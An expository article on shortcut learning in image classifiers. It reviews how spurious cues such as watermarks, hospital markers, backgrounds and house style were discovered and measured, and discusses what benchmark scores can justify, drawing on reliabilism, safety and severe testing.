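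To confirm that the features mattered, they collected web photographs that showed a feature without the object. Four ImageNet models labelled feeders with no bird as "hummingbird". The models could give that label even to bees on a feeder, although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

Generic benchmarks are badly suited to finding this kind of shortcut. Each picture in ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R shows the object that its label names, so no picture labeled "hummingbird" would show a feeder without a bird. Relying on the feeder would lower a model's score only if a feeder appeared with another class, as it did with the bees, and might otherwise raise it.

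In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to CLIP. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal representation into many components, only a few of which are active for any one picture. For each class, they estimated how much each component normally contributes. They then looked for pictures from outside the class that CLIP confidently assigned to it because a component's contribution was unusually large, and inspected those components.

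This produced over 220 failure cases in CLIP, but many are not shortcuts. Some come from words with two meanings, such as "crane", or from compound names, such as "Egyptian cat". The rest involve writing in the picture or spurious visual correlations.

In a clearer example, from skin cancer, Dreyer and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of a medical CLIP model and found that a component for a red hue counted as evidence against melanoma. Making the images redder lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% but raised accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. The average of the two fell by only about 3 points. If melanomas made up less than about 42% of the test images, overall accuracy would have risen, so a generic test of colour changes could have recorded the shortcut's effect as an improvement.

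These searches still depend on a person recognising what a component represents. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) note in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* that saliency maps are similarly hard to interpret when people cannot see the cue. For example, a network can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, though clinicians generally cannot. The camera and compression traces described earlier pose the same problem. The paper's method compares a model's saliency maps with those of a network trained to predict a suspected attribute. It can therefore handle cues people cannot see, but someone must name the attribute first.

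### Wrong answers and suspiciously good scores

Individual mistakes on general benchmarks can also lead to unanticipated cues. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, began with 11,225 questions about pictures that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had answered wrongly. The questions came from ordinary collections, not from tests of changed data. The researchers narrowed them down in stages:

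1. GPT-4o examined its own errors and attributed 1,717 of them to a spurious correlation, naming a possible cue for each.
2. People reviewed these and accepted 194.
3. An image generator made ten pictures with each cue and ten without it. Yang and colleagues kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate when the cue was present.

In one example, an umbrella leads a model to answer that the weather is rainy when the sun is shining. Researchers could find this cue without suspecting umbrellas in advance, but they had to read the errors one by one because the benchmark score alone would not have revealed it.

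The 124 cases make up 1.1% of the errors, but this is not an estimate of the share of errors that shortcuts cause, because the first stage could keep only cues that GPT-4o could name and the last stage is lenient. With ten pictures in each group, a 30-point difference is three pictures. If a cue had no effect and a model was right half the time, chance would produce such a difference about 13% of the time. With three independent models, at least one would pass about a third of the time. Since 64% of the candidates passed, chance is unlikely to explain most of them, but some of the 124 may not be real.

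An unusually high score can also arouse suspicion. Classifiers trained on a popular collection of real and fake news articles routinely achieve F1 scores above 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, considered this implausible for a task that usually requires checking facts outside the article. The real articles all came from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones came from other outlets. A classifier given only each article's subject category got every answer right, because real and fake articles shared no categories.

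Verma removed the obvious clues (the subject field, the name "Reuters" and duplicate articles), but F1 fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Even without the 1,000 most informative words, a simple classifier scored 0.926, because it was using differences in house style throughout the text.

Testing on new topics exposed the shortcut, but testing on newer articles barely did. Verma used average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks fake articles above real ones. The score was 0.9995 on the ordinary test and 0.9964 when the test articles were newer than the training articles, since house style had barely changed. On new topics it fell to 0.9475. A larger language model did better on the ordinary test, but its score fell more than twice as much on new topics.

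Verma also tested the classifiers on LIAR, a separate collection of political statements, where they ranked true and false statements little better than chance. This much harsher test is harder to interpret because the statements average 18 words, compared with 415 for the articles, so a classifier without any shortcut might also struggle.

### Routes to discovery

The table compares the cases. "Changed data" includes both generic benchmarks and data from other sources.

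| Case | Cue | First sign | What identified the cue | Warning from changed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartons (Li and colleagues) | Watermark | Unclear; the account starts with watermarked training pictures | Saliency maps and added watermarks | ImageNet-R gap did not change when a repair reduced reliance |
| Pneumonia (Zech and colleagues) | Hospital identity | Lower AUC at other hospitals | A network that recognised hospitals; varied pneumonia rates | Yes, for the network trained on both hospitals |
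| Covid (DeGrave and colleagues) | Markers and patient position | The way researchers had combined datasets | Saliency maps, generated X-rays and swapped markers | Yes, but some cues also worked on the outside data |
| ImageNet objects (Neuhaus and colleagues) | Bird feeders and other features | Systematic search | Network components, human review and web photographs | None reported |
| Skin lesions (Dreyer and colleagues) | Red hue | Systematic search | Network components and recoloured pictures | None reported |
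| Questions about pictures (Yang and colleagues) | 124 cues, such as umbrellas | Individual wrong answers | Review by GPT-4o and people; generated pictures | Not applicable; the errors came from ordinary benchmarks |
| Fake news (Verma) | Subject category and house style | Implausibly high scores | A classifier without the text; word weights | Almost none from newer articles; yes from new topics |

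None of these discoveries began with a poor score on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R or ObjectNet. Testing on outside data gave its clearest early warnings in the two X-ray cases, where the data came from the kind of setting where a hospital might use the model.

But published cases are not a random sample of shortcuts, so these proportions can't be used to estimate how often each route works. Researchers who present a new search method choose examples it can find, and a visible watermark makes a more convincing illustration than a faint statistical trace. A company that notices a bad benchmark score and fixes the model may never publish the case, which would make generic benchmarks look less useful than they are. Shortcuts that every available method misses are absent from the table.

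## Error analysis: what a fall in accuracy is due to

In the two X-ray cases, accuracy fell on outside data, and the researchers then had to find out why. As with WILDS, the new data may be harder, for example because the labels are less reliable, the objects smaller or the classes easier to confuse. The dispute over CounterAnimal, a set of wildlife photographs, shows that these causes are hard to separate even when a test targets a single cue.

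### Photographs chosen to mislead CLIP

Most distribution-shift benchmarks were designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet models. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) set out to build a benchmark for CLIP models, which learn from captioned web images. They downloaded 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife. They removed photographs that were mislabelled or damaged, or in which the animal was largely hidden or did not fill most of the frame. They then labelled each background by hand, for example as snow, grass or water.

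Next, they ran one CLIP model on the photographs. For each animal, the background on which the model was most accurate became the easy group, and the least accurate became the hard group. They kept only animals for which accuracy differed by more than 5% between the two groups. The resulting dataset has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

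Across all the animals, this model's accuracy fell from 67.1% on the easy photographs to 37.0% on the hard ones. Other CLIP models, which were not used in the selection, lost between about 7 and 24 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP models rely on backgrounds, and *SwordBench* (2026), a later benchmark that reuses the photographs, interprets the fall the same way.

Some evidence for this reading comes from Wang and colleagues, who used a search tool for web training images to count how often each animal appeared on its two backgrounds. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they list, so a model could have learned the association from its training data.

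They also found that ImageNet models lost less accuracy than CLIP models, but this result depends on the choice of backgrounds. A second version, CounterAnimal-I, pairs some animals with different backgrounds. The hard background for box turtles, for example, is water instead of earth. The table compares CLIP and ImageNet models that have similar accuracy on the easy photographs. The two CLIP models are a smaller and a larger transformer, both trained on the LAION-400M collection.

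| Model | CounterAnimal, easy | CounterAnimal, hard | Fall | CounterAnimal-I, easy | CounterAnimal-I, hard | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 | 73.7 | 53.2 | 20.5 |
| VGG-11 (ImageNet) | 73.4 | 56.1 | 17.3 | 73.8 | 46.7 | 27.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 80.9 | 63.3 | 17.6 | 78.0 | 60.9 | 17.1 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 | 80.7 | 53.0 | 27.7 |

The ImageNet models lose less accuracy in the first version and much more in the second. A developer who wanted to know which kind of model relies less on backgrounds would reach opposite conclusions from the two versions.

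A more basic problem, as with OODSelect, is that Wang and colleagues chose the groups by a model's own accuracy, so anything that made photographs hard for that model could put them in the hard group. The model recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky but only 41.8% of those in trees. A vulture against the sky is usually flying with its wings spread, while one in a tree is perched and may be partly behind branches. A partly hidden bird is harder for other models too, so their lower accuracy on the hard photographs does not show that the background is the cause.

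Part of the fall came from the wording of the phrase that CLIP compares with each picture, such as "A photo of" followed by the animal's name. When Wang and colleagues used the average of 80 phrasings instead of a single one, the original model's fall shrank from 30.2 to 23.5 points. They conclude that their selection had mainly overfitted to that one phrase. Dreyer and colleagues found that CLIP does better than simple linear classifiers when there are spurious correlations, but much worse when a class name is ambiguous or a picture contains writing.

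Many of the mistakes are also near misses, where the correct animal is among the model's top five guesses but not ranked first. The accuracy of OpenAI's version of ViT-L/14 fell from 85.4% to 70.3% on the hard photographs, but its top-five accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 93.2%.

### Assigning each error to the animal or the background

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to find out what caused the individual mistakes. They tested a CLIP model that misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, then sorted its errors as follows:

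1. CLIP's network divides a picture into small patches. Agarwal and colleagues grouped the patches that the network represents similarly into seven clusters.
2. They blocked the network from using one cluster at a time and recorded how much this weakened the match between the picture and the label the model had chosen. If the match is s for the whole picture and sₖ without cluster k, the cluster's weight is s − sₖ divided by the sum of these differences over all clusters.
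3. They turned the weights into a heatmap and compared it with an outline of the foreground drawn by another program, GroundedSAM. An error counted as background-driven if the heatmap overlapped more with the background.
4. For the remaining errors, they asked GPT-4o whether the correct class and the chosen one look alike. If so, they counted the error as a confusion between similar classes.

Backgrounds caused 6.23% of the errors on the easy photographs and 7.26% on the hard ones, while confusions between similar classes made up 60.4% of all errors. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the fall in accuracy is a poor measure of reliance on backgrounds.

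The two background percentages are close, but they are shares of different error totals. Background-driven errors affected about 2.0% of all easy photographs (6.23% of 32.1%) and 3.4% of all hard ones. Their rate rose by more than two thirds, faster than the overall error rate. But the increase is only 1.4 points, so by this method the background accounts for about a tenth of the 14.5-point fall in accuracy.

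That estimate is probably too low, because the heatmap shows what supported the wrong answer, not what was missing from the right one. Suppose that a polar bear's appearance adds 5 points to the score for "polar bear" and 6 to the score for "brown bear", and that snow adds 2 to "polar bear". The model is then right on snow, by 7 to 6, and wrong on grass, by 6 to 5. All the support for "brown bear" comes from the animal, so the method would record the error on grass as a confusion between similar classes, even though the model was right on snow only because of the snow.

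A second dataset in the same paper suggests that such cases are common. To make COVAR, Agarwal and colleagues took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image editor to put each object on 20 backgrounds, giving 33,000 pictures. The CLIP model classified 52.2% of them correctly, on average 23.8 points lower than its accuracy on the original pictures. About half of its errors therefore appeared only after the background changed. Yet the heatmap method attributed just 15.6% of the errors to the background, so it seems to miss most of the errors that a change of background causes.

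The editor might have damaged some objects, which would also lower accuracy. But the supplement to the conference version of *Concept Regions Matter* (2026) reports a study in which 41 people rated how well the edited pictures preserved the object, and the average was 4.86 out of 5. The supplement also lists the model's most frequent labels on each background. On railway tracks, these were "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car", though most of the objects placed there were not trains.

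The result also depends on other choices. GroundedSAM's outlines include distracting objects, such as a bucket next to an animal, so an error caused by relying on the bucket would count as foreground-driven. GPT-4o received only the class names, not the photographs. On misclassified Waterbirds pictures, the new heatmaps gave an average attention to the background of 0.164, compared with 0.042 for an older method, TextSpan. TextSpan would probably have found even fewer background-driven errors in CounterAnimal, so the low figure is not specific to the new heatmaps, though both methods could overlook a missing background.

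There is reasonable evidence that the heatmaps highlight parts of the picture that matter. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the most highly ranked pixels with noise, accuracy fell faster than with any other method they tried. The outlines were also accurate, with an average overlap of 0.93 with hand-checked ones, where 1 is perfect. The main weakness is therefore the assumption that if the model used the animal, the background did not cause the error.

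### Taking the background away

Removing the background tests its effect more directly. If the background caused the whole fall in accuracy, the easy and hard photographs should be about equally difficult without it. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, used a segmentation program to outline the objects in each photograph, greyed out everything outside the animal, and cropped the picture around it. For a CLIP ViT-L/14, the accuracy gap between the easy and hard groups shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points.

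On Waterbirds, where backgrounds are known to be the problem, the same procedure raised accuracy on the worst group from 83.6% to 96.0%. The remaining 8.5 points on CounterAnimal are therefore unlikely to simply reflect a failure to remove the background. Rubinstein and colleagues suggest that the hard photographs are harder for other reasons, and that backgrounds are a factor but perhaps not the main one.

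The 6.5 points that disappeared may overstate the effect of backgrounds, because cropping also makes the animals larger and centres them. The result may also be biased because Rubinstein and colleagues chose the outline for which the model gave the correct label the highest probability, which requires knowing that label. This made little difference, since the gap was 8.8 points when they chose the outline by the models' confidence instead.

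They also tried AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that receives the outline as extra information but still sees the whole picture. Its gap shrank only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence against the background explanation, because the model could still use the background. Two strong CLIP models trained on carefully filtered data provide stronger evidence, because their gaps of about 10 and 6 points hardly changed when the background was grey. Nearly all of the gap in these two models seems to have other causes.

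Together, the two analyses make it hard to attribute the whole fall in accuracy to backgrounds. For the ViT-L/14, removing the background and cropping closed about 43% of the gap, whereas the analysis using heatmaps attributed a tenth to backgrounds in a smaller model. The removal experiment is better evidence because it changes the suspected cause and measures the result. Neither figure applies to CLIP models in general.

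### Small objects and crowded photographs

An object's size and a shortcut can work together to lower accuracy. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) cut objects out of ImageNet pictures, filled in the gaps, and pasted the objects back at different sizes, either on their own backgrounds or on those from other pictures. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 for objects in the centre.

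| Share of the picture that the object fills | Own background | Random background |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 65.9% | 46.6% |
| 14% | 56.5% | 28.4% |
| 6% | 38.6% | 8.7% |

With the largest objects, a random background lowered the model's accuracy by 19 points, to about 70% of its original level. With the smallest, it lowered accuracy by 30 points, to less than a quarter of its original level. Moving the object to a corner had a much smaller effect. When an object is small, the model gets less information from it and has more background to be misled by.

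Agarwal and colleagues found the same pattern when they shrank the objects in COVAR. The CLIP model's accuracy fell from 52.2% to 25.0%, and the share of background-driven errors rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. For example, the model recognised an African elephant on a railway track at its normal size but labelled a smaller copy "freight car". Showing the objects from new viewpoints lowered accuracy almost as much, to 26.1%, but the share of background-driven errors rose only to 16.8%, so similar falls in accuracy can have quite different causes.

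CounterAnimal may understate how much CLIP relies on backgrounds in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues removed photographs in which the animal did not fill most of the frame. This made the test fairer, but it also excluded the pictures in which the background would probably matter most.

In the reanalysis of ObjectNet mentioned earlier, Borji objected that Barbu and colleagues had run the classifiers on whole photographs, many of which show several objects. A model that answers "mug" when the label is "kettle" may be correctly naming a mug on the same counter. Running the classifiers on the labelled object alone recovered part of the lost accuracy, but a large fall remained, and Borji agreed that the dataset is very difficult for these models.

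The recovered part is hard to interpret because isolating the object removes other objects that could fairly be the answer, removes the room, and enlarges the object. Some of the improvement could therefore come from removing a misleading background, which is what ObjectNet was meant to test. Fatima and colleagues cite research in which zooming in on the centre of ObjectNet pictures gave higher accuracy than zooming in on any other position. This shows that most of the objects are near the centre, but it does not show which of these changes raised accuracy.

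### When the test is no longer new to the model

For models trained on web data, a high score can be just as hard to interpret as a low one. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most corruptions in ImageNet-C are no longer out of distribution for such models, because the web is full of blurry, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. A model may do well because it learned to handle unfamiliar input or because the input was familiar.

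They give three kinds of evidence. They easily found similar pictures by searching LAION's web images for the names of the corruptions and related terms. Models also did much better on ImageNet-C than on LAION-C, a new benchmark with stranger distortions. Finally, they measured each benchmark's distance from LAION's images using FID, which compares two sets of pictures by the features that a network extracts. The distance was about 40 for ImageNet-C and 70 for LAION-C.

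The searches show that such pictures exist in the training data, but not that they are common enough to explain the scores. The comparison of accuracy is even weaker evidence, because a test can be harder without being less familiar. Li and colleagues set their strongest distortions so that either people or a standard model would do no better than chance. The FID result is more direct evidence, though it depends on the features of a particular CLIP network. The argument is plausible overall, but these results don't show how much of a given model's score comes from exposure.

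LAION-C applies six distortions, each at five levels, to ImageNet pictures grouped into 16 broad classes:

- **Mosaic** rebuilds the picture from small pictures of similar colour.
- **Glitched** shifts strips of the picture sideways and separates the colours.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as bent line segments.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with overlapping figures.
- **Stickers** pastes in pieces of other pictures.
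- **Luminance checkerboard** makes neighbouring squares much lighter or darker.

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, and also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample. Average accuracy on the 16-class version of ImageNet-C stayed close to 60% or above, while accuracy on LAION-C was much lower and varied more. For nine models pretrained on LAION-2B, a larger web collection, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 points on LAION-C and about 10 on other common benchmarks. Some of this difference may come from pooling LAION-C's five levels, across which accuracy ranges from nearly perfect to chance.

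Nineteen people also classified LAION-C's distorted pictures in a laboratory. The best models matched or outperformed the best of these people. Since people also struggle with many of the pictures, a low score is weak evidence of a shortcut. The distortion may simply have hidden the object.

LAION-C also shares a limit of ImageNet-C. Its distortions don't replace the background, so a polar bear under a checkerboard of light and dark squares is still on snow. Li and colleagues chose the distortions partly because they disrupt texture, colour and local detail, all of which researchers already suspected models of relying on. LAION-C is probably a better test than ImageNet-C of how web-trained models handle unusual images, but probably not a better test of whether they rely on snow to recognise polar bears.

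Exposure is an even more likely explanation for high scores on ImageNet-R, because the web contains many similar renditions with captions. Li and colleagues cite Mayilvahanan and others, who found that LAION-400M overlaps with test sets defined by style. They also report that recent models' scores on ImageNet-era tests are levelling off near the top, which makes the models harder to tell apart.

A model trained on many drawings may well have learned to rely less on texture, in which case its high score on ImageNet-R reflects a real improvement. But it may also have learned separate cues for drawings, such as their conventional surroundings. It would do well on ImageNet-R either way, so the score is much less useful as a test for shortcuts and is closer to an ID score.

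ObjectNet is probably less affected. Barbu and colleagues commissioned its photographs, and few people post pictures of a kettle lying on its side in a bedroom. But the photographs have been public for years, so developers would need to check whether their training data includes copies. Similar doubts arose earlier about the effective robustness of models with different training data, and about the vision-language models that did well on the OODSelect subsets.

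CounterAnimal shows that training on more web data of the same kind does not necessarily remove a weakness. A CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M lost 20.9 points of accuracy between the easy and hard photographs, and one trained on LAION-2B, which has about five times as many images, lost 20.0. A third, trained on DataComp-1B, which is smaller than LAION-2B but more carefully filtered, lost 16.1.

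## What a good or bad score justifies believing

Error analysis takes time and access to the model, so a doctor deciding whether to act on a diagnostic model's answers may have only its test scores. Philosophers of machine learning disagree about what such scores can justify, partly because they disagree about whether it matters why a model is right.

### Reliability as a justification

Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, who developed the theory, compares such a process to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next cup is more likely to be good too, and the drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works.

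Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply the idea to computer simulations, which involve too many steps for anyone to check. Under their *computational reliabilism*, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable. They list four sources of evidence for reliability:

- **Verification and validation** check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements.
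- **Robustness analysis** checks whether sufficiently different models give the same result.
- **A history of implementations** records which methods have succeeded and which have failed.
- **Expert knowledge** is a fairly weak source on its own, because it can be idiosyncratic.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the account to machine learning and includes benchmarking and the use of out-of-distribution data among the indicators of reliability.

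Robustness analysis doesn't carry over easily to image classifiers. Agreement between models is good evidence only if they are unlikely to share a mistake, and classifiers trained on the same pictures may all have learned the same shortcut. Shared shortcuts are also one possible explanation for accuracy on the line.

Durán and Formanek go beyond ordinary reliabilism by also requiring researchers who trust a method of checking to be able to give reasons for thinking it reliable. By this standard, a good score on a generic benchmark is evidence about shortcuts only if researchers have reason to think that such scores track a model's reliance on them. In the question-answering study by Štefánik and colleagues, scores tracked this reliance for the news articles but hardly at all for the search-engine questions.

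### Right for the wrong reason

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that reliability is not enough for trust. Someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to be right forms a true belief, but only by luck. Vandenburgh thinks a Covid classifier that relies on the space above a patient's shoulders may also be right only by luck, even if it is highly accurate.

He therefore requires beliefs to be *safe*, meaning they could not easily have been false. The belief about the time is unsafe because the clock would have shown the same time a minute later. Similarly, a model's correct label for a gull on water is unsafe if the model would also have labeled a warbler on that water a gull. High overall accuracy can hide unsafe answers. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that almost never reports it will be right about 98% of the time.

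Reliabilists can reject safety as a condition for justification and still take the practical problem seriously. The bird classifier is reliable only while gulls mostly appear on water and warblers on land. Its past accuracy doesn't indicate when this pattern will end, because it was measured only at times and places where the pattern held.

However, using an irrelevant feature is not always a fault. Vandenburgh gives the example of a model that receives two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and must report the value of x. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and answers 1 if z is above 0.5. The irrelevant input y affects z, but z is 0 whenever x is 0 and at least 1 whenever x is 1, so the answer is always correct. A benchmark would not detect the use of y, but this would not harm users. They need to know whether a change in the irrelevant feature could make the answer wrong. A test of the model's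 answers can show this if it includes the right cases.

### Whether broad testing is enough

A reliabilist can reply that users can trust a model without knowing which cue it uses. If the model stays accurate across a wide range of conditions, either it does not depend much on an unstable cue or the cue still works in those conditions, so users can rely on the model there. This reasoning is sound, but the tests must cover the conditions in which the model will be used.

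Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that an ordinary test score justifies a conclusion about new examples if the test data are independent of the model, the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. With 10,000 such examples, for instance, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 0.8 points. Any broader conclusion needs further assumptions, which Freiesleben and Zezulka want researchers to state and support with evidence.

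*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives two conditions under which strong benchmark performance indicates broader generalization: the models must not have trained on the benchmark, and they must have learned the intended concepts. A tester looking for shortcuts cannot assume the second condition, because the test is supposed to establish it.

Random sampling could support the reliabilist's reply without any such assumption. Suppose testers draw five hospitals at random from the many that plan to use a model, and it does well at all five. A model that fails at 45% of the hospitals would still have about a 5% chance of passing at all five (0.55⁵), so the testers could conclude with about 95% confidence only that the failure rate is no higher than about 45%. Lowering that limit to 5% with the same confidence would take 59 hospitals without a failure. Testing more patients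 at the same five hospitals would not lower it.

Testing a model at a sample of hospitals can expose a shortcut that nobody suspects, provided that the shortcut causes failures at enough of them. Generic benchmarks don't sample conditions this way. ImageNet-C contains 3.75 million corrupted pictures but only 15 hand-picked kinds of corruption. The large number of pictures makes the score precise for those kinds but adds little information about others.

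### Tests that a flawed model would probably fail

The philosopher Deborah Mayo offers a way to judge tests whose conditions are not a random sample. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2026) says that data support a claim only if the claim agrees with the data and it is highly probable that the claim would not have passed the test so well if it were false. She calls this probability the *severity* of the test the claim has passed. Her blog post *Sensitivity and Severity* (2023) gives a minimal version, under which there is no evidence for a claim if little has been done that could have exposed its flaws.

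Suppose a model recognises cows well in blurred photographs. This is consistent with the claim that it does not rely on pastures, but a model that did rely on them would probably have done well too, because blurring leaves the pasture in place. The test of that claim therefore has low severity, however high the score.

A study of faces that Durán discusses shows how a careful check can still miss shortcuts. Wu and Zhang trained a network to sort more than 1,850 ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals, and reported an AUC of 0.954. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%. This is evidence that the original result did not come from overfitting, but a network that relied on differences in how the two groups' photographs were taken would also have failed on random labels. Wu and Zhang tried to account for lighting, angle and clothing separately, but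 this helps only with differences they thought of.

Durán's main objection is that criminality is a social and legal category, so even very accurate sorting would not justify believing that someone is a criminal because of their face. More testing of the same kind would not answer that objection.

Mayo also warns against comparing only two explanations when others are possible. A single white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, but it is very weak evidence that 90% of swans are white. Likewise, if a model is less accurate on photographs with unusual backgrounds, that refutes the claim that it handles them as well as ordinary ones. It doesn't show that the model relies on backgrounds until testers have ruled out other causes, such as smaller or partly hidden animals.

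### An invented example

Made-up numbers can show how much a generic benchmark score should change someone's mind. Suppose a developer thinks a model is 50% likely to rely on some unknown spurious feature. The developer tests the model on a suite of distribution-shifted data. The model fails if its accuracy drops by more than a limit set in advance, and passes otherwise.

The suite has a 30% chance of disturbing the correlation between the unknown cue and the label. If it does, and the model relies on the cue, accuracy falls with probability 80%. In all other cases, accuracy falls for unrelated reasons with probability 20%. The probability of a fall is therefore

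- with reliance: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38
- without reliance: 0.20

After a fall, the probability that the model relies on the shortcut is 0.38/(0.38 + 0.20), or about 66%. After a pass, it is 0.62/(0.62 + 0.80), or about 44%. A pass lowers the developer's estimate by only six points, because a model with the shortcut would have passed 62% of the time.

These probabilities differ from what Mayo calls severity, which measures how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. If the model passes, the severity for the claim that it does not rely on a spurious feature is 38%, the chance that a model with such reliance would have failed. The severity would be the same for a developer who began 90% sure of reliance, even though that developer would still be 87% sure after a pass.

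The table shows how two improvements would change the result, again starting from even odds.

| Suite | Probability of reliance after a fall | Probability of reliance after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66% | 44% |
| Unrelated falls occur 5% of the time instead of 20% | 85% | 43% |
| The suite has a 90% chance of disturbing the correlation instead of 30% | 79% | 25% |
| Both improvements | 94% | 22% |

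Ruling out unrelated causes makes a fall much more convincing as evidence of a shortcut but hardly affects a pass. Testers can do this by checking that people find the new pictures no harder, or by training a second model partly on the new source, as in WILDS. How large a drop must be to count as a fall also matters. All six models in the original ObjectNet test lost at least 40 points, so counting any loss as a fall would be almost useless for telling models apart.

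A pass is more informative mainly when the suite is more likely to disturb the cue. Running several suites can help, but only if they differ in what they leave unchanged. If five suites each had an independent 30% chance of disturbing the cue, passing all five would lower the probability that the model relies on it to 22%. If the five always disturbed it together or not at all, that probability could not fall below 41%, however many similar suites the model passed. ImageNet-C and LAION-C are close to the second case for a shortcut based on scenery, because neither replaces the background.

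Selective reporting can make even a varied collection of benchmarks uninformative. With five independent suites, a model that relies on the shortcut has a better than 99% chance of passing at least one, so a developer who reports only the best result provides almost no evidence against reliance. On Mayo's account, the severity of a test depends on how the testers chose what to report as well as on the result.

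The 30% is the hardest number to estimate. It depends on how the designers chose what to change and on which cues models tend to learn. Researchers could estimate it roughly by planting many different cues in training data and counting how often a suite disturbs them. But researchers can only plant cues they have thought of, and the unknown ones might be harder to disturb.

### Robust to what

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that calling a model robust is incomplete until one says what should stay stable and under which changes. Their definition has four parts: a target T, such as accuracy; a modifier M, such as the hospital that supplies the data; a domain D of changes to the modifier; and a tolerance α. The target is robust if

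d(T, T after setting M to m) ≤ α for every m in D

where d measures how far the target moves. The Camelyon17 results show why each part matters. Compared with the training hospitals, accuracy was about 8 points lower at the fourth hospital and 23 points lower at the fifth. With a tolerance of 10 points, the model is robust if the domain contains only the fourth hospital, but not if it contains both. Every condition in the domain has to meet the tolerance, so an average such as the mean corruption error cannot establish robustness in this sense.

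Freiesleben and Grote think that a domain containing every possible change makes little sense. They cite the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which concern the limits of learning without assumptions, and note that every model's performance drops on some data. They also prefer the term "robustness" to "OOD generalization", because the latter does not specify the new distributions or how large a loss is acceptable.

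Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that even a demand limited to small changes can be impossible for any useful classifier to meet. Suppose that whenever a classifier labels a realistic picture "cow", it must give the same label to every realistic picture within some fixed distance. Suppose also that any realistic picture can be turned into any other through a series of realistic pictures, in steps shorter than that distance. If the classifier labels a picture of a cow "cow", it must then give that label to every picture in a series leading from the cow to a camel, including the camel. The same argument applies to any two pictures, so only classifiers that label every picture "cow" or none meet the demand. Hornischer finds the demand too weak if the distance can vary between pictures, and finds a probabilistic version more promising.

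Restricting the domain makes robustness possible to test, but a model may still rely on a cue that the testers did not anticipate. Testers can specify only the changes they have thought of, such as changes in hospital, viewpoint or blur. A change of hospital may also alter cues that nobody has listed, but any finite suite leaves some features unchanged, or changes them without weakening their relation to the label.

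A suite that changed every feature would not solve the problem either, because it would also remove the legitimate information. To decide what to preserve, testers need some view of which features are legitimate. Grote, Genin and Sullivan point out in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that incomplete knowledge of causes often makes it hard to tell spurious relationships from meaningful ones.

### Reliability for an intended use

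A user may not need robustness to most changes. Vandenburgh requires it only for changes expected in deployment. He describes a Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid. Its answers can be safe at a hospital where SARS is very rare, but are unsafe where SARS is common. Durán and Formanek likewise quote a standard definition of validation that judges a model relative to its intended uses. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on the European Union's AI Act, applies the same idea to regulation and suggests less tolerance for lost accuracy where errors are riskier, as in clinical decisions.

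On this view, a hospital can ignore how a model performs on cartoons and test it on a random sample of its own recent patients. The hospital may even have good reason to prefer a model that uses a shortcut. In the two-feature example, the classifier that uses the spurious feature is more accurate on average unless the correlation reverses in more than about 19% of cases.

This is a good answer to the complaint that no suite can test everything. It also makes the definition of the intended use very important. Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. He describes it as successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local doctors' best judgment. This disagreement is a reason not to assume that reliability in one country carries over to another, though it doesn't prove that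 the system was wrong.

Recent patients can also be the wrong sample for the intended use. In the earlier example of collapsed lungs, a classifier that looks for a chest tube could do very well on a random sample of a hospital's records and still miss untreated patients. To catch this, testers would have to select X-rays taken before treatment. They could do that without suspecting the tube, as long as they thought about when doctors will use the model.

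Conditions can also change after the test. A hospital that doesn't know the cue cannot watch for changes in it, but it can keep comparing a random sample of the model's answers with diagnoses that doctors later confirm. If accuracy fell from 92.1% to 76.0%, as it does in the two-feature example when the spurious feature loses its relation to the label, checking about 100 cases would almost always reveal the drop. Some patients would have received wrong answers by then, and for some diseases confirmation takes years.

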